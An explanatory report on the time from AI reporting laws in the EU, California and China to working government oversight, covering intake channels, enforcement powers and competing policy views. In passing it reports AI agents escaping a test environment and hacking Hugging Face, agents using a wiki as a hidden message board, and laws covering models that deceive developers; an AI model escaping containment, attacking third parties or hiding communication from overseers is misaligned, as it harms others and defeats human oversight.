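# How long it takes for AI reporting laws to become working government oversight

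## From a reporting law to working oversight: the steps and how to time them

Several governments now require developers of advanced artificial intelligence to report on what they build. Each such law creates a reporting mandate, a legal duty to disclose specified information to a government body, the public or both. The information may concern a model's abilities, the dangers its developer found in testing, or an accident after release. After a law is signed, months or years may pass before an official reads anything useful under it, and that official may still have no power to respond. Whether the law informs the government in time to matter depends on how long it takes for officials to get both useful reports and the power to act on them.

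Most of the evidence comes from three regimes. The European Union's AI Act sets duties for providers of general-purpose AI models, which can be used for many tasks, and adds further duties for the most capable models, which it classes as posing systemic risk. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises these providers. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, requires frontier developers (companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations) to publish safety information. They must also report critical safety incidents, which the law defines as four kinds of event, to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). China's Interim Measures on generative AI require many services offered to the public to undergo a security assessment and complete a filing (*bei'an*) with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). The Library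 of Congress's *China: Generative AI Measures Finalized* (2023) reports that the CAC issued the rules jointly with six other regulators.

### Five marks

Five dates divide the time between a law and the oversight it promises.

| Mark | What happens on that day |
|---|---|
| Enactment | An authority signs the law or formally issues it |
| Application date | The duty begins to bind developers |
| Intake channel open | Developers can submit through a portal, form or procedure that keeps their submissions confidential |
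| First usable report assessed | Government staff finish examining a report that can change what the government knows or does |
| Power to compel or penalise | A public body gains the legal power to demand information, order a change or seek a penalty |

The last mark combines the power to demand documents with the power to penalize refusal, because companies could otherwise ignore the demands without consequence. The European Commission's *Article 101*, the AI Act's provision on fines for these providers, covers companies that do not properly supply requested information.

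The marks can come in almost any order after enactment, and one can even come before it. Legislatures give different parts of a law different start dates, and agencies build some things early and others late. In the EU, the duties applied a year before the enforcement powers did, and during that year the AI Office could engage with providers only informally (Christoph 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). SB 53 sets no later start date for penalties, so California's Attorney General could sue a large developer as soon as the duty applied, even if nobody at Cal OES was ready to read a report. China had a filing system before it had the law. Bit Wise, in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, traces the system to rules on recommendation algorithms from March 2022, more than a year before the Interim Measures, although regulators later added a second, stricter procedure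 for generative AI alongside it.

Oversight works only once a government body can receive reports, assess them, ask for more information and act on what it learns. Many governments have some of these abilities. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries and found most of them relatively well prepared in institutions and organisation, but fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The assessment used public information, so it may have missed arrangements that governments don't make public. Even so, founding an agency seems to be easier than setting up stable reporting arrangements.

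The fourth mark depends on a report being usable, which means it has enough detail, and reaches people with enough skill, to change what a government knows or does. A report that meets the legal minimum can fall far short of that. Under California's SB 53, the incident form has to cover the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for AI models and datasets. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) asked how hard the environment had been to escape, how long OpenAI took to notice, whether similar incidents had come first, and whether any of the harm was continuing. A developer could complete California's form on time without answering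 any of these questions.

### Three documents that go by the name "report"

Claims about how quickly reporting began often go wrong because they mix up documents that do different jobs.

Developers can start publishing safety documents the day the duty applies, because publication needs no portal or government staff. SB 53 requires large frontier developers (those with over $500 million in annual revenue) to publish a framework describing how they assess and manage catastrophic risk. Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report when it deploys a new model. Anyone can read these documents, including journalists and researchers who can check the contents. But developers may redact trade secrets and security details, and no official has to read the published versions.

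A confidential submission goes to an agency and can contain what the public version leaves out. Under SB 53, large frontier developers must send Cal OES a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, by default every three months. In the EU, the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* list incident reports, safety frameworks and model reports among the documents that go to the AI Office. Some submissions may go unread. SB 53 requires Cal OES to review the incident reports that developers file, but doesn't require it to review the quarterly risk summaries.

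A developer that applies for permission has to wait for an answer. Bit Wise quotes two scholars of Chinese AI policy who reached nearly opposite conclusions about whether China's filing works this way. Angela Huyue Zhang reported lawyers' observations that many firms now only register their security assessments, while Matt Sheehan found that regulators withheld acceptance until a model satisfied them, which made registration work like a licence. Bit Wise's own interviews with Chinese lawyers in 2024 support Sheehan for public-facing products. Companies gave the authorities test accounts before launch and sometimes had to retrain their models several times before the CAC was satisfied. The interviewees contradicted one another on some details and said the procedure kept changing. But *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) also describes the filing as requiring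 a passed assessment before release, and this reading is better supported.

The distinction matters for timing because it determines who is harmed by delay. A company can't sell its product while its application sits unread, so it has a strong reason to press the agency to hurry. A developer that files a confidential submission can carry on before anyone reads it, and the public bears whatever risk the document describes.

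### What a government has to build

After a reporting law is signed, the government must write implementing rules, issue guidance, obtain a budget and staff, set up secure systems, and develop procedures for verifying what developers send before oversight can work.

Implementing rules set out how an agency can use the powers a law gives it. The AI Act allows the European Commission to request access to a model in order to evaluate it. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), each request must specify the technical means and a time limit. Access can extend to the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and to the infrastructure that hosts it, and the Commission can require the provider to disable logging that would track what the evaluators do. A provider facing a fine gets at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings. Without such rules, the Commission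 would probably have to argue each of these points in its first case. The rules took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, eight days after the power to fine. Cal OES has much less room to make rules. SB 53 authorises it to adopt only regulations that designate federal standards developers may follow instead of the state's incident-reporting rules, so it has no express power to add to what an incident report must contain. Arnold and Llerena want agencies to have rulemaking authority for this reason.

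Guidance specifies what developers should send. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), an expert study for the state's governor, lists four things that any incident-reporting system must specify: which events count, what information to include, who must or may report, and who receives the report. Statutes tend to cover these in general terms. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* dates the template to 4 November 2025, three months after EU providers became legally required to report such incidents. In China, a 2025 national standard serves a similar purpose; *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (2026) describes it as the de facto benchmark for registering large models.

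Without guidance, each developer decides for itself what the law covers, and the definitions leave much open to interpretation. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) found that the AI Act's definition of a serious incident rests mainly on harm that has already occurred, whereas SB 53 also covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that shows increased catastrophic risk. Lawyers can dispute whether a given event was deception. Arnold and Llerena checked the Hugging Face breach against California's law clause by clause and could not say with confidence that the law required OpenAI to report it.

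Staff are a running cost, which makes them easy to underfund. *The California Report* gives an estimate that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, would need billions of dollars over ten years to administer and review mandatory reports of cyber incidents. That programme covers far more companies than the few that train frontier models, so the figure doesn't predict the cost of AI reporting, but it shows that reviewing reports is a substantial part of the expense. An agency that receives more filings than its staff can review has to prioritise some or fall behind. One Chinese lawyer told Bit Wise that the CAC was struggling with the number of filings and was considering using the full procedure only for high-risk models. California also still had to decide how to triage incident information more than a year after SB 53 became law, according to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues,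 2026).

A secure reporting system protects both developers' secrets and the public, since a report on a dangerous ability or an unpatched flaw could help an attacker who obtained it. SB 53 limits access to internal-use reports to personnel with a specific need to know and exempts the reports from the state's public records law. Developers and members of the public submit reports through a portal linked from Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page. The EU's equivalent is a platform called EU SEND. In EU enforcement proceedings, a digital document counts as received only on the day the Commission sends an acknowledgement, and a file with an unverifiable signature does not count at all. If a government opens its channel late, developers have to report without a safe way to do so, and cautious ones have a reason to write as little as possible.

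Reporting laws most often leave out verification. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), an advocacy paper, objects that California has no systematic way to check compliance and must rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) accepts much of this, acknowledging that a developer could understate the risks of a model that no outsider can examine. But it finds only weak incentives to mislead, partly because published frameworks leave a written record that regulators can hold against a company later. SB 53 somewhat strengthens that argument by prohibiting materially false statements about catastrophic risk, though it excuses those made reasonably and in good faith. A written record is less effective at exposing honest mistakes than at deterring lies,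 because if a developer has misjudged its own model, only someone with access to the model is likely to find out. The EU's evaluation powers and China's test accounts both provide such access. SB 53 gives Cal OES no access to models and no express power to ask follow-up questions.

### Counting the days

A lead time is the number of calendar days from the day an authority signs or formally issues a law to a named later mark. Accounts differ on which starting date to use. The AI Act carries the date 13 June 2024 in its title, but Christoph puts its passage in August 2024, when it entered into force. The choice between these dates changes every EU lead time by 49 days. Entry into force is also a poor starting point because it need not bind anyone. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 113* shows that a regulation's chapters can apply on dates spread over several years after it enters into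 force.

Time in the legislature is separate from the lead time, and adding the two together would hide how quickly the agencies worked. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, an entry in a database of AI laws, records that the bill was proposed on 7 January 2025 and enacted on 29 September, 265 days later. That period matters for judging how fast a democracy can respond to a new danger, but it measures the political process.

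The fourth mark is hard to date exactly because agencies rarely announce that they have finished reading a confidential document, but it can be placed between two limits. Assessment under a mandate can hardly begin before the duty applies and the channel opens, and it must have happened by the first public sign of it, such as an agency's summary of the incidents it has reviewed. When these limits are far apart, the date is best given as a range.

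A hypothetical law shows how much depends on these choices. A legislator introduces the bill 300 days before the governor signs it on day 0. The reporting duty applies from day 90. The agency opens its portal on day 150, and its analysts finish assessing the first usable report on day 330. On day 455, the agency gains the power to demand documents and impose fines.

| From | To | Days |
|---|---|---|
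| Signature | Duty applies | 90 |
| Duty applies | First usable report assessed | 240 |
| Signature | First usable report assessed | 330 |
| Signature | Power to compel or penalise | 455 |
| Introduction of the bill | Power to compel or penalise | 755 |

A supporter can truthfully say this law took three months, and a critic can say it took more than two years, but functioning oversight begins on day 455. The table also doesn't show why the order of the last two marks matters. If the report that analysts finished on day 330 described an urgent danger, the agency would know about it for 125 days before it could order anyone to do anything. If the two marks were reversed, the total would stay the same, but the agency could impose fines for four months without having assessed any usable reports.

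Whether 455 days is a long time depends on how much the technology changes in that time. People with short timelines think AI will probably match the best human experts or AI researchers within a few years. For someone who expects this in three years, the invented law's 455 days are about 40% of the remaining time, compared with about 4% for someone who expects it in thirty.

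## Four views on whether governments are moving fast enough

A gap of 455 days between a law and working oversight, like the one in the invented example, looks reckless to some people and hasty to others. Most of the argument comes from four positions:

- The urgency view: implementation is too slow for the technology, so governments must take stronger measures at once.
- The disclosure-first view: governments should start by making developers disclose, because disclosure produces the evidence and skill that later rules need.
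- The substance view: what developers must report, and what the agency may do with it, matters more than how soon reporting begins.
- The readiness view: duties should wait until standards and authorities exist, because early rules cost a lot and may lock in mistakes.

Many people hold parts of more than one, and some who seem to hold a view have said less than it requires.

### The urgency view

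After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, Chloé Touzet, policy lead at the non-profit SaferAI, called the episode a clear warning shot. "We can't rely on luck in the future," Touzet said in The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*. These remarks support only part of the urgency view, because Touzet is talking about how dangerous the technology has become and doesn't say in them that governments are implementing their laws too slowly or need stronger ones.

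Some European lawmakers have complained about the pace. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament (MEP), accused the Commission of failing to keep up with AI and said its working methods didn't suit such fast-changing developments. He also said enforcement of the AI Act was "not on the level" he would like (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). In May 2026 Voss and four other MEPs had warned the Commission that the AI Office's resources did not seem to be growing in line with its tasks. The Next Web put the unit that evaluates the most capable models at 36 people. In July, dozens of AI experts joined MEPs and think tanks in an open letter urging the AI Office to use its powers as soon as concerns arise. These critics want the Commission to apply the existing law faster and with more staff, which it could do without new legislation.

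Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, goes much further in *RTFB* (2026). He endorses two bills that California legislators introduced on 7 December 2026. AB 1 would toughen SB 53 by placing evaluators inside the companies, strengthening enforcement and lowering the computing threshold tenfold. SB 27 would slow AI development by capping the share of computing power that companies can devote to AI research, setting minimum spending on safety and security, and making companies wait before using a new model in that research. It could also limit how fast capabilities advance. Mowshowitz supports SB 27 because he thinks recursive self-improvement, in which AI takes over the work of building better AI, could be less than a year away.

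A year earlier, Mowshowitz would not have endorsed a bill like SB 27, for fear that officials would implement it badly or too aggressively. Mowshowitz still has that fear but now thinks the risk of a bad law is worth taking because waiting has become more dangerous. This argument is stronger than simple alarm because it accepts that hurried rules can be poor ones. But it depends heavily on the forecast of when the danger will arrive. Someone who expects it in twenty years could accept the rest of the argument and still prefer to wait.

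The forecast also leaves little time for the bill to take effect. SB 53 spent 265 days in the legislature. On the same schedule, SB 27 would become law in late August 2027, and officials would have about three months of Mowshowitz's year left to implement it. The government would also have to decide how the limits should change over time, which takes staff who can judge what the models can do. Mowshowitz could reply that a late limit is better than none, and that the forecast may be somewhat early. Even so, a stronger law doesn't remove the delay between signature and oversight, and may lengthen it by giving officials more to build.

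Stronger measures also need definitions that officials can enforce. The technology writer Ben Lorica (2026) asks in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* whether a ban on recursive self-improvement would cover a coding agent that improves a training pipeline, or one that runs experiments and picks the best results. Lorica thinks an AI catastrophe is unlikely and prefers to apply existing laws industry by industry, but the question is fair whatever the odds of catastrophe. To enforce a cap on computing for AI research under SB 27, officials would first have to decide which of a company's computing work counted as research.

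### The disclosure-first view

In their report on SB 53 for the Carnegie Endowment, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues say policymakers face an "evidence dilemma". AI changes so quickly that governments may entrench policies that don't work if they act early, but may leave the public open to serious harm if they wait while they gather evidence.

Disclosure laws rely on companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, because companies hold much of the technical expertise. Public bodies then check the companies' claims. Legislators can use the results to write later rules, and officials learn how to assess AI risks in the process. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues call this "trust but verify", a phrase they take from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* describes California's strategy similarly, and adds that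 it avoids halting the development of a technology that many people consider economically and scientifically important.

John Bailey makes a related case in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a study of the California, New York and Illinois laws for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank. He argues that prescriptive rules can't keep up with AI, which makes mandatory transparency "the right starting point". Mowshowitz starts from the same observation about speed but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, worrying that light rules will be too weak when the danger arrives. Both could be right, since a rule can be out of date and too weak at the same time.

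Another argument for starting disclosure early doesn't depend on short timelines. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock assume that governments will need years to build the institutions to govern transformative AI, and conclude that governments can't wait until it exists to start. The paper allows for a transition over the next few years or decades, and lists reporting requirements among the steps to take as soon as possible because they raise regulatory capacity without creating significant barriers to innovation. Winter and Bullock are therefore close to the urgency view on when to begin, but they differ from Mowshowitz on what to begin with, since the purpose of SB 27 is to slow the companies down.

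The disclosure-first view depends on governments completing the later steps, and SB 53 does little for the "verify" part because it gives Cal OES no access to models. A disclosure law can also entrench mistakes, since early choices can be hard to undo. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues expect California's initial decisions about which companies to cover, how much detail to require and how to triage incidents to shape the state's approach for years. Still, a badly designed form probably does less damage than a badly designed limit on research.

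Singer, Ziosi and colleagues say SB 53 "should not be the final chapter". They want California to strengthen its evaluation capacity, make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for recursive self-improvement. They also have a stake in the law's approach. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, one of the writers, co-led the California study that first set it out and has since joined Anthropic, which such laws regulate. Another, Michael Chen, now works at Cal OES. Their support is therefore weaker evidence than an outside assessment, although they know the law unusually well and readily list its gaps.

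### The substance view

Arnold and Llerena make the fullest case for putting the content of reports and the powers of agencies first. They find that existing state laws do little to close the gap between what companies and governments know about AI. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident involve actual harm, which the government and the public would often hear about anyway. The fourth depends on deception and increased catastrophic risk, and officials may be unable to judge either without the details a report should provide. Arnold and Llerena would instead require a report whenever an event is likely to change what the government or the public understands about the risks. That would include unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced abilities in biology or hacking, and security failures, even when nobody has been hurt.

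They also want agencies to be able to follow up. Arnold and Llerena conclude that agencies need investigative powers because officials often can't know which details they need until after a serious event. Agencies must then pass the information to someone who can use it. States often lack the expertise and resources to deal with threats to national security, yet some state laws restrict them from sharing what they learn about companies' internal use of models. A company has done most of the work of reporting by the time it files, so leaving the report with an agency that has little authority wastes that effort.

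Arnold and Llerena would let companies report many incidents more slowly, so that staff could deal with the problem first, but the most severe would still need a rapid response. They also warn that governments will struggle to act quickly without knowing what the most advanced internal models can do. One can reasonably infer from their priorities that a law's substance matters more than an early start. Opening a reporting portal six months sooner will gain very little if the law doesn't cover the important events.

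The argument is about more than incident reports. ARI complains that SB 53 doesn't require developers to reduce the catastrophic risks they find. In the EU, the AI Office can demand documents and evaluate models itself. Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* that this access is necessary but leaves out an important kind of evidence. Developers decide what "safe" means, when an evaluation is conclusive and when to stop testing, and nothing compels them to disclose these as decisions. Two companies could stop testing at quite different points and both report that a model passed its safety tests. Martino Lena proposes a public taxonomy that would make such choices visible without dictating them.

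The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that in August 2026 OpenAI asked the state to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation, as its own were when they attacked Hugging Face. The company made this request although it had fought California's earlier AI safety bill in 2024 and did not support SB 53 until after the governor had signed it. Developers would have to monitor these models for serious incidents, which OpenAI defined narrowly as conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. OpenAI also wanted stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development.

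The request supports the substance view on which models the law should cover. It gives less support to that view on the agency's powers, because the changes The Next Web describes are all duties for developers and include no new investigative powers for Cal OES. OpenAI also partly agrees with the urgency view. Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, called for a national law with mandatory safety standards and a built-in way to pause development.

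OpenAI may have commercial reasons for asking for more regulation. Darren Kimura, chief executive of a company that makes AI control systems, said in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) that the changes could create a "moat" by raising costs for smaller competitors. How serious that is depends on which companies the new duties would cover. SB 53 already applies its framework requirement only to large frontier developers, and legislators could limit monitoring duties in the same way. Kimura also accepted that the protections might be necessary even if they helped OpenAI. A company's motives are weak evidence of whether its proposal is sound, but they are a good reason to check what it left out.

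### The readiness view

The European Commission gave the most official version of this argument when it proposed postponing parts of the AI Act. Its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) reported that consultations had found delays in appointing national authorities and the bodies that check products, and a lack of standards, guidance and compliance tools. It warned that these delays could significantly increase costs for businesses and public authorities and slow innovation. The Commission therefore proposed linking the start of the rules for high-risk AI systems to the availability of standards or other support. High-risk systems are those used in sensitive areas such as recruitment, or built into products such as medical devices. Niestadt's briefing for the European Parliament, also titled *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), describes delays in appointing authorities and publishing standards too.

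Standards turn broad legal requirements into specific steps, and a company that follows an officially recognised standard is legally presumed to comply. *AI omnibus* (2026), a paper by the technology trade association DIGITALEUROPE, argues that without standards, guidance and working authorities "compliance is not realistically possible". It says companies typically need at least 12 months to adopt a standard after it is officially cited, and that several national authorities expected to lack full enforcement capacity until 2027.

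Small companies have the most sympathetic case for delay. Sebastiano Toffaletti, who heads an association of small digital companies, reported in *Why delaying AI Act enforcement is essential for European SMEs* that 15 of the 45 planned standards were out by October 2025, and that only eight of the EU's 27 member states had clearly appointed authorities to oversee the market. The association's members could guess what the law required and risk expensive rework, or hold back their products. Larger competitors have compliance departments to absorb such costs. Toffaletti wanted enforcement against small firms to begin no sooner than six months after all the relevant standards, guidance and test environments were in place.

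That proposal would let the slowest standards committee or government determine when the law begins. DIGITALEUROPE preferred fixed dates, partly because companies need to plan. EU lawmakers postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028 through an amending law in force from 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. One reason, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, was to give companies the standards and guidelines before the requirements took effect.

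The Commission didn't weigh the savings from delay against the harm the delay might allow. It estimated that the proposal as a whole would save roughly €297 million to €433 million, but it prepared no impact assessment, arguing that the changes were technical and offered no options worth comparing. That argument is hard to accept for a postponement of more than a year, since the Commission could have compared it with keeping the original dates.

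DIGITALEUROPE's argument about locking in mistakes is directed at the Omnibus itself. It objected that because the Commission had combined an urgent postponement with wider amendments, legislators would rush the whole package through and lock in bad design choices for years. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues describe an evidence dilemma that more clearly reflects the broader worry that early rules entrench bad policy.

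The delays in the Omnibus don't apply to the reporting duties for general-purpose models. The Commission said the obligations for these models already applied, and DIGITALEUROPE noted that a code of practice was supporting them in the absence of standards, so neither should be cited as asking to postpone frontier reporting. A medical device maker may need a technical standard to show that its product complies, but a company can describe an accident without one.

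The readiness argument is stronger for more demanding frontier rules. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) finds that a policy blueprint from OpenAI lists obligations, including severe-risk evaluations and comparable transparency reports, without stating what must happen before companies can meet them. Companies can't produce comparable reports, for example, until someone has decided what they should measure and how. But this is a reason to put the steps in order, and governments could start on the prerequisites immediately.

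### Where the four views part

The disagreement comes down to four questions.

| Disputed point | Finding | View it would favour |
|---|---|---|
| How long does implementation take? | Several years | Disclosure-first, because the building must start early |
| | A few months | Readiness, because governments could wait for standards and still act in time |
| Can governments shorten it? | Yes, with money, staff and early preparation | Urgency, because pressure would bring oversight sooner |
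| | No, because the work can't be rushed without serious errors | Readiness if the danger is distant, disclosure-first if it is near |
| Do the reports inform governments? | Yes, they change what officials know or do | Disclosure-first |
| | No, they are too thin or reach people who can't act | Substance |
| How soon will advanced AI come? | Within a few years | Urgency |
| | In several decades | Readiness, or a gradual form of disclosure-first |

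Short timelines to advanced AI support the urgency view only if governments can get stronger measures working before the danger arrives. If advanced AI is two years away and implementation takes three years even with maximum effort, a new agency with broad powers would come too late. It would then make more sense to enlarge an existing agency or rely on duties that need little preparation, such as publication.

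How much harm a delay does also depends on how useful the reports are. If they contain almost nothing, legislators would do better to spend the time improving the law than to implement it faster. Thin reports would most weaken the disclosure-first view, which relies on them to justify and shape every later rule. They would be less of a problem for Mowshowitz, who already thinks there is enough evidence to act.

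## The European Union: two years from law to enforcement powers

The timeline of the EU's AI Act is one test of the claim that implementation takes years. The Commission gained the power to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose AI models 780 days after signature. For the last 365 of those days, developers had legal duties that no authority could enforce.

| Date | What happens | Days since signature | Days since previous date |
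|---|---|---|---|
| 13 June 2024 | Signature | 0 | – |
| 1 August 2024 | Entry into force | 49 | 49 |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties apply to newly released models | 415 | 366 |
| 2 August 2026 | Enforcement powers begin | 780 | 365 |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for models on the market before 2 August 2025 | 1,145 | 365 |

Legislators wrote these dates into the Act, so the 780 days don't measure how quickly the Commission worked. Even a fully staffed AI Office with every procedure in place could not have fined a model provider before 2 August 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) describes the final year as a grace period that gave providers time to work with the AI Office on meeting the standards.

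According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, providers of models that were already on the market when the duties began generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply, more than three years after the law was signed. Developers replace their best models so often that this extension probably covers few of the most capable ones today, but it still matters for older models that many people use.

The Digital Omnibus changed none of these dates. It did postpone the separate rules for high-risk systems, which will now apply to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027, 487 days later than planned (Patašiūtė, Prakapavičius and Tihomirova, *European legal update*, 2026).

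The Omnibus expanded the AI Office's work to include supervising AI systems whose provider also built the underlying model, and those built into very large online platforms. While the law was being negotiated, Christoph warned that these tasks would worsen the office's staff shortage.

### What the Commission prepared, and what slipped

The AI Office could start early because the Commission had created it in January 2024, about five months before the law was signed. Most other preparations finished close to the date they were first needed, and some finished after it.

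| Preparation | Needed by | Ready | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code of Practice | 2 May 2025 (legal deadline) | 10 July 2025 | 69 days late |
| Guidelines on the duties | 2 August 2025 (duties begin) | July 2025 | Weeks early |
| Template for incident reports | 2 August 2025 (duties begin) | 4 November 2025 | 94 days late |
| Scientific panel | 2 August 2026 (powers begin) | 1 June 2026 | 62 days early |
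| Rules of procedure | 2 August 2026 (powers begin) | 10 August 2026 | 8 days late |

Only the Code of Practice had its own legal deadline. It is a voluntary document that turns the Act's general duties into specific commitments on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Nearly 1,000 participants helped develop it, according to PPC Land's *EU publishes final General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The Code was late, which left developers 23 days to study the final text before the duties began. The delay affected the Commission much less, because it could not have enforced those duties for another year anyway. If the duties and the enforcement powers had started on the same day, the Commission would have had to choose between fining companies that had barely read the Code and waiting to enforce the duties.

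The guidelines also came out in July 2025. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that they help a company work out whether its model counts as general-purpose, whether the company is legally the provider, and whether an exemption applies. The incident template took longer, so a developer that had a serious accident in September 2025 had to report it without an official form showing what to include.

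The Commission finished the rules of procedure late. Officials were still drafting them on 2 December 2025, day 537, according to Bertuzzi's *Enforcement of AI models’ rules in preparation by EU Commission* (2025). The Commission then took comments on a draft from 12 March to 9 April 2026, according to CMS's *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026), and adopted the final text on 20 July. The rules took effect eight days after the powers did. This gap probably made no practical difference, because the rules cover model evaluations and fines, and the Commission began with requests for information.

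Recruiting the scientific panel took longest. This group of 60 independent experts advises the AI Office and can formally alert it to a dangerous model. The Commission issued the rules for setting up the panel on 7 March 2025 and appointed its members 451 days later. According to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), applications opened on 16 June 2025 and closed on 14 September. The Commission then took 260 days to announce the members. The selection rules required candidates to have current expertise and no conflicts of interest, and the panel had to include at least one expert from every member state and no more than three from any country.

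The panel was in place before the enforcement powers, but it could have been useful sooner. If a simple majority of its members agree, the panel can send the European Commission an alert, which can lead the Commission to class a model as posing systemic risk and so bring it under stricter duties. Those duties had applied for 303 days before there was a panel to send alerts. The panel can also save time in an investigation, because the rules of procedure let the Commission appoint a panel member directly to evaluate a model, whereas outside experts normally have to come through a public call.

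### What developers have to send

The strictest duties apply to providers of models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after a model meets this threshold or the provider expects it to. Steptoe's *EU AI Act obligations for GPAI models now applicable* notes that the two weeks can start before training ends, because companies plan their computing in advance. The Commission can therefore learn about a powerful model before its release, although the amount of computing used to train it doesn't tell officials what it can do.

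More of that information is in the technical documentation, which describes the model and how the company developed it. Providers must keep this documentation up to date and give it to the AI Office on request. The office therefore has to know what to ask for and needs staff with time to read what it receives.

Companies that have signed the Code also submit two safety documents. The Safety and Security Framework explains how the company assesses and manages systemic risks in general, and a Model Report applies that process to a particular model. The European Commission asks companies that haven't signed to report how they intend to comply by other means. Most of the large developers have signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, lists Meta as the main exception and says X signed only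 the safety and security chapter. Christoph expects companies outside the Code to face more requests and need to give more detail.

Providers must also report serious incidents and possible corrective measures "without undue delay", which the Act doesn't define in days. To encourage reporting, the Commission says that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* compares this to EU rules on data breaches, where reporting a breach doesn't automatically lead to a penalty, but says the principle may not hold in practice.

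In one early case, nobody outside the Commission and OpenAI can tell whether the company reported an incident on time, because the filing date has not been disclosed. On 5 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board. Two days later, the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report about it. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier would not say when the report had arrived, although OpenAI's leadership had reportedly known about the incident for weeks.

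Developers submit notifications, safety documents and incident reports through the EU SEND platform. The date it opened to AI providers is less clear than the dates of the legal steps. The duties began on 2 August 2025 (day 415), and the Commission says it has received information from providers since that year. Providers therefore probably had a way to submit information between then and the end of 2025 (day 566), but it may not have been EU SEND at first.

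When enforcement began, the Commission added ways for people other than the developers to report concerns. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* lists a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a channel for companies that build on someone else's model. These could be valuable because the documents all come from the developer, which may have missed a problem or have reasons to play it down.

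### The year without enforcement

From August 2025 to August 2026, the AI Office relied mainly on what it calls technical compliance dialogues, in which staff examine how a provider assesses and reduces systemic risks, ask questions, and press for improvements. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls the dialogues "a first tool of choice" and says the office will continue them now that it has formal powers. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU, found the office very cooperative during this period.

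The Commission says the dialogues were meant to improve providers' practices, and that most of the relevant providers were implementing the Code. But its account doesn't name any practice that a provider changed because of the dialogues. The dialogues did give the office a working relationship with some companies. When it sent its first formal requests in August 2026, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, said that some providers didn't need one because the Commission had been in very close contact with them for months.

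Other evidence suggests that dialogue worked poorly with companies that didn't want to share information. In March 2026 an official said that some smaller providers had been forthcoming while larger ones were hesitant (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*). This is a serious weakness because the larger companies generally build the most capable models. They were also reluctant to provide a summary of training data that the law already required. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* found that many developers had supplied only cursory information about their training data or none, and that some had ignored informal questions about copyright.

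The Next Web reported just before the powers began that the AI Office and its outside evaluators had also struggled for months to get access to some frontier models for testing, including Anthropic's Mythos. By 10 September 2026, 39 days after the powers began, the EU's cybersecurity agency was testing both Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The legal powers may have made the companies more cooperative, but the cybersecurity agency is a separate body, and the summer's incidents had given both companies other reasons to allow testing.

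The grace year gave officials time to recruit, write procedures and learn how companies manage risk. But a company that withheld information during that year faced no immediate penalty, so the office learned most from companies that were willing to talk.

### How many people supervise the models

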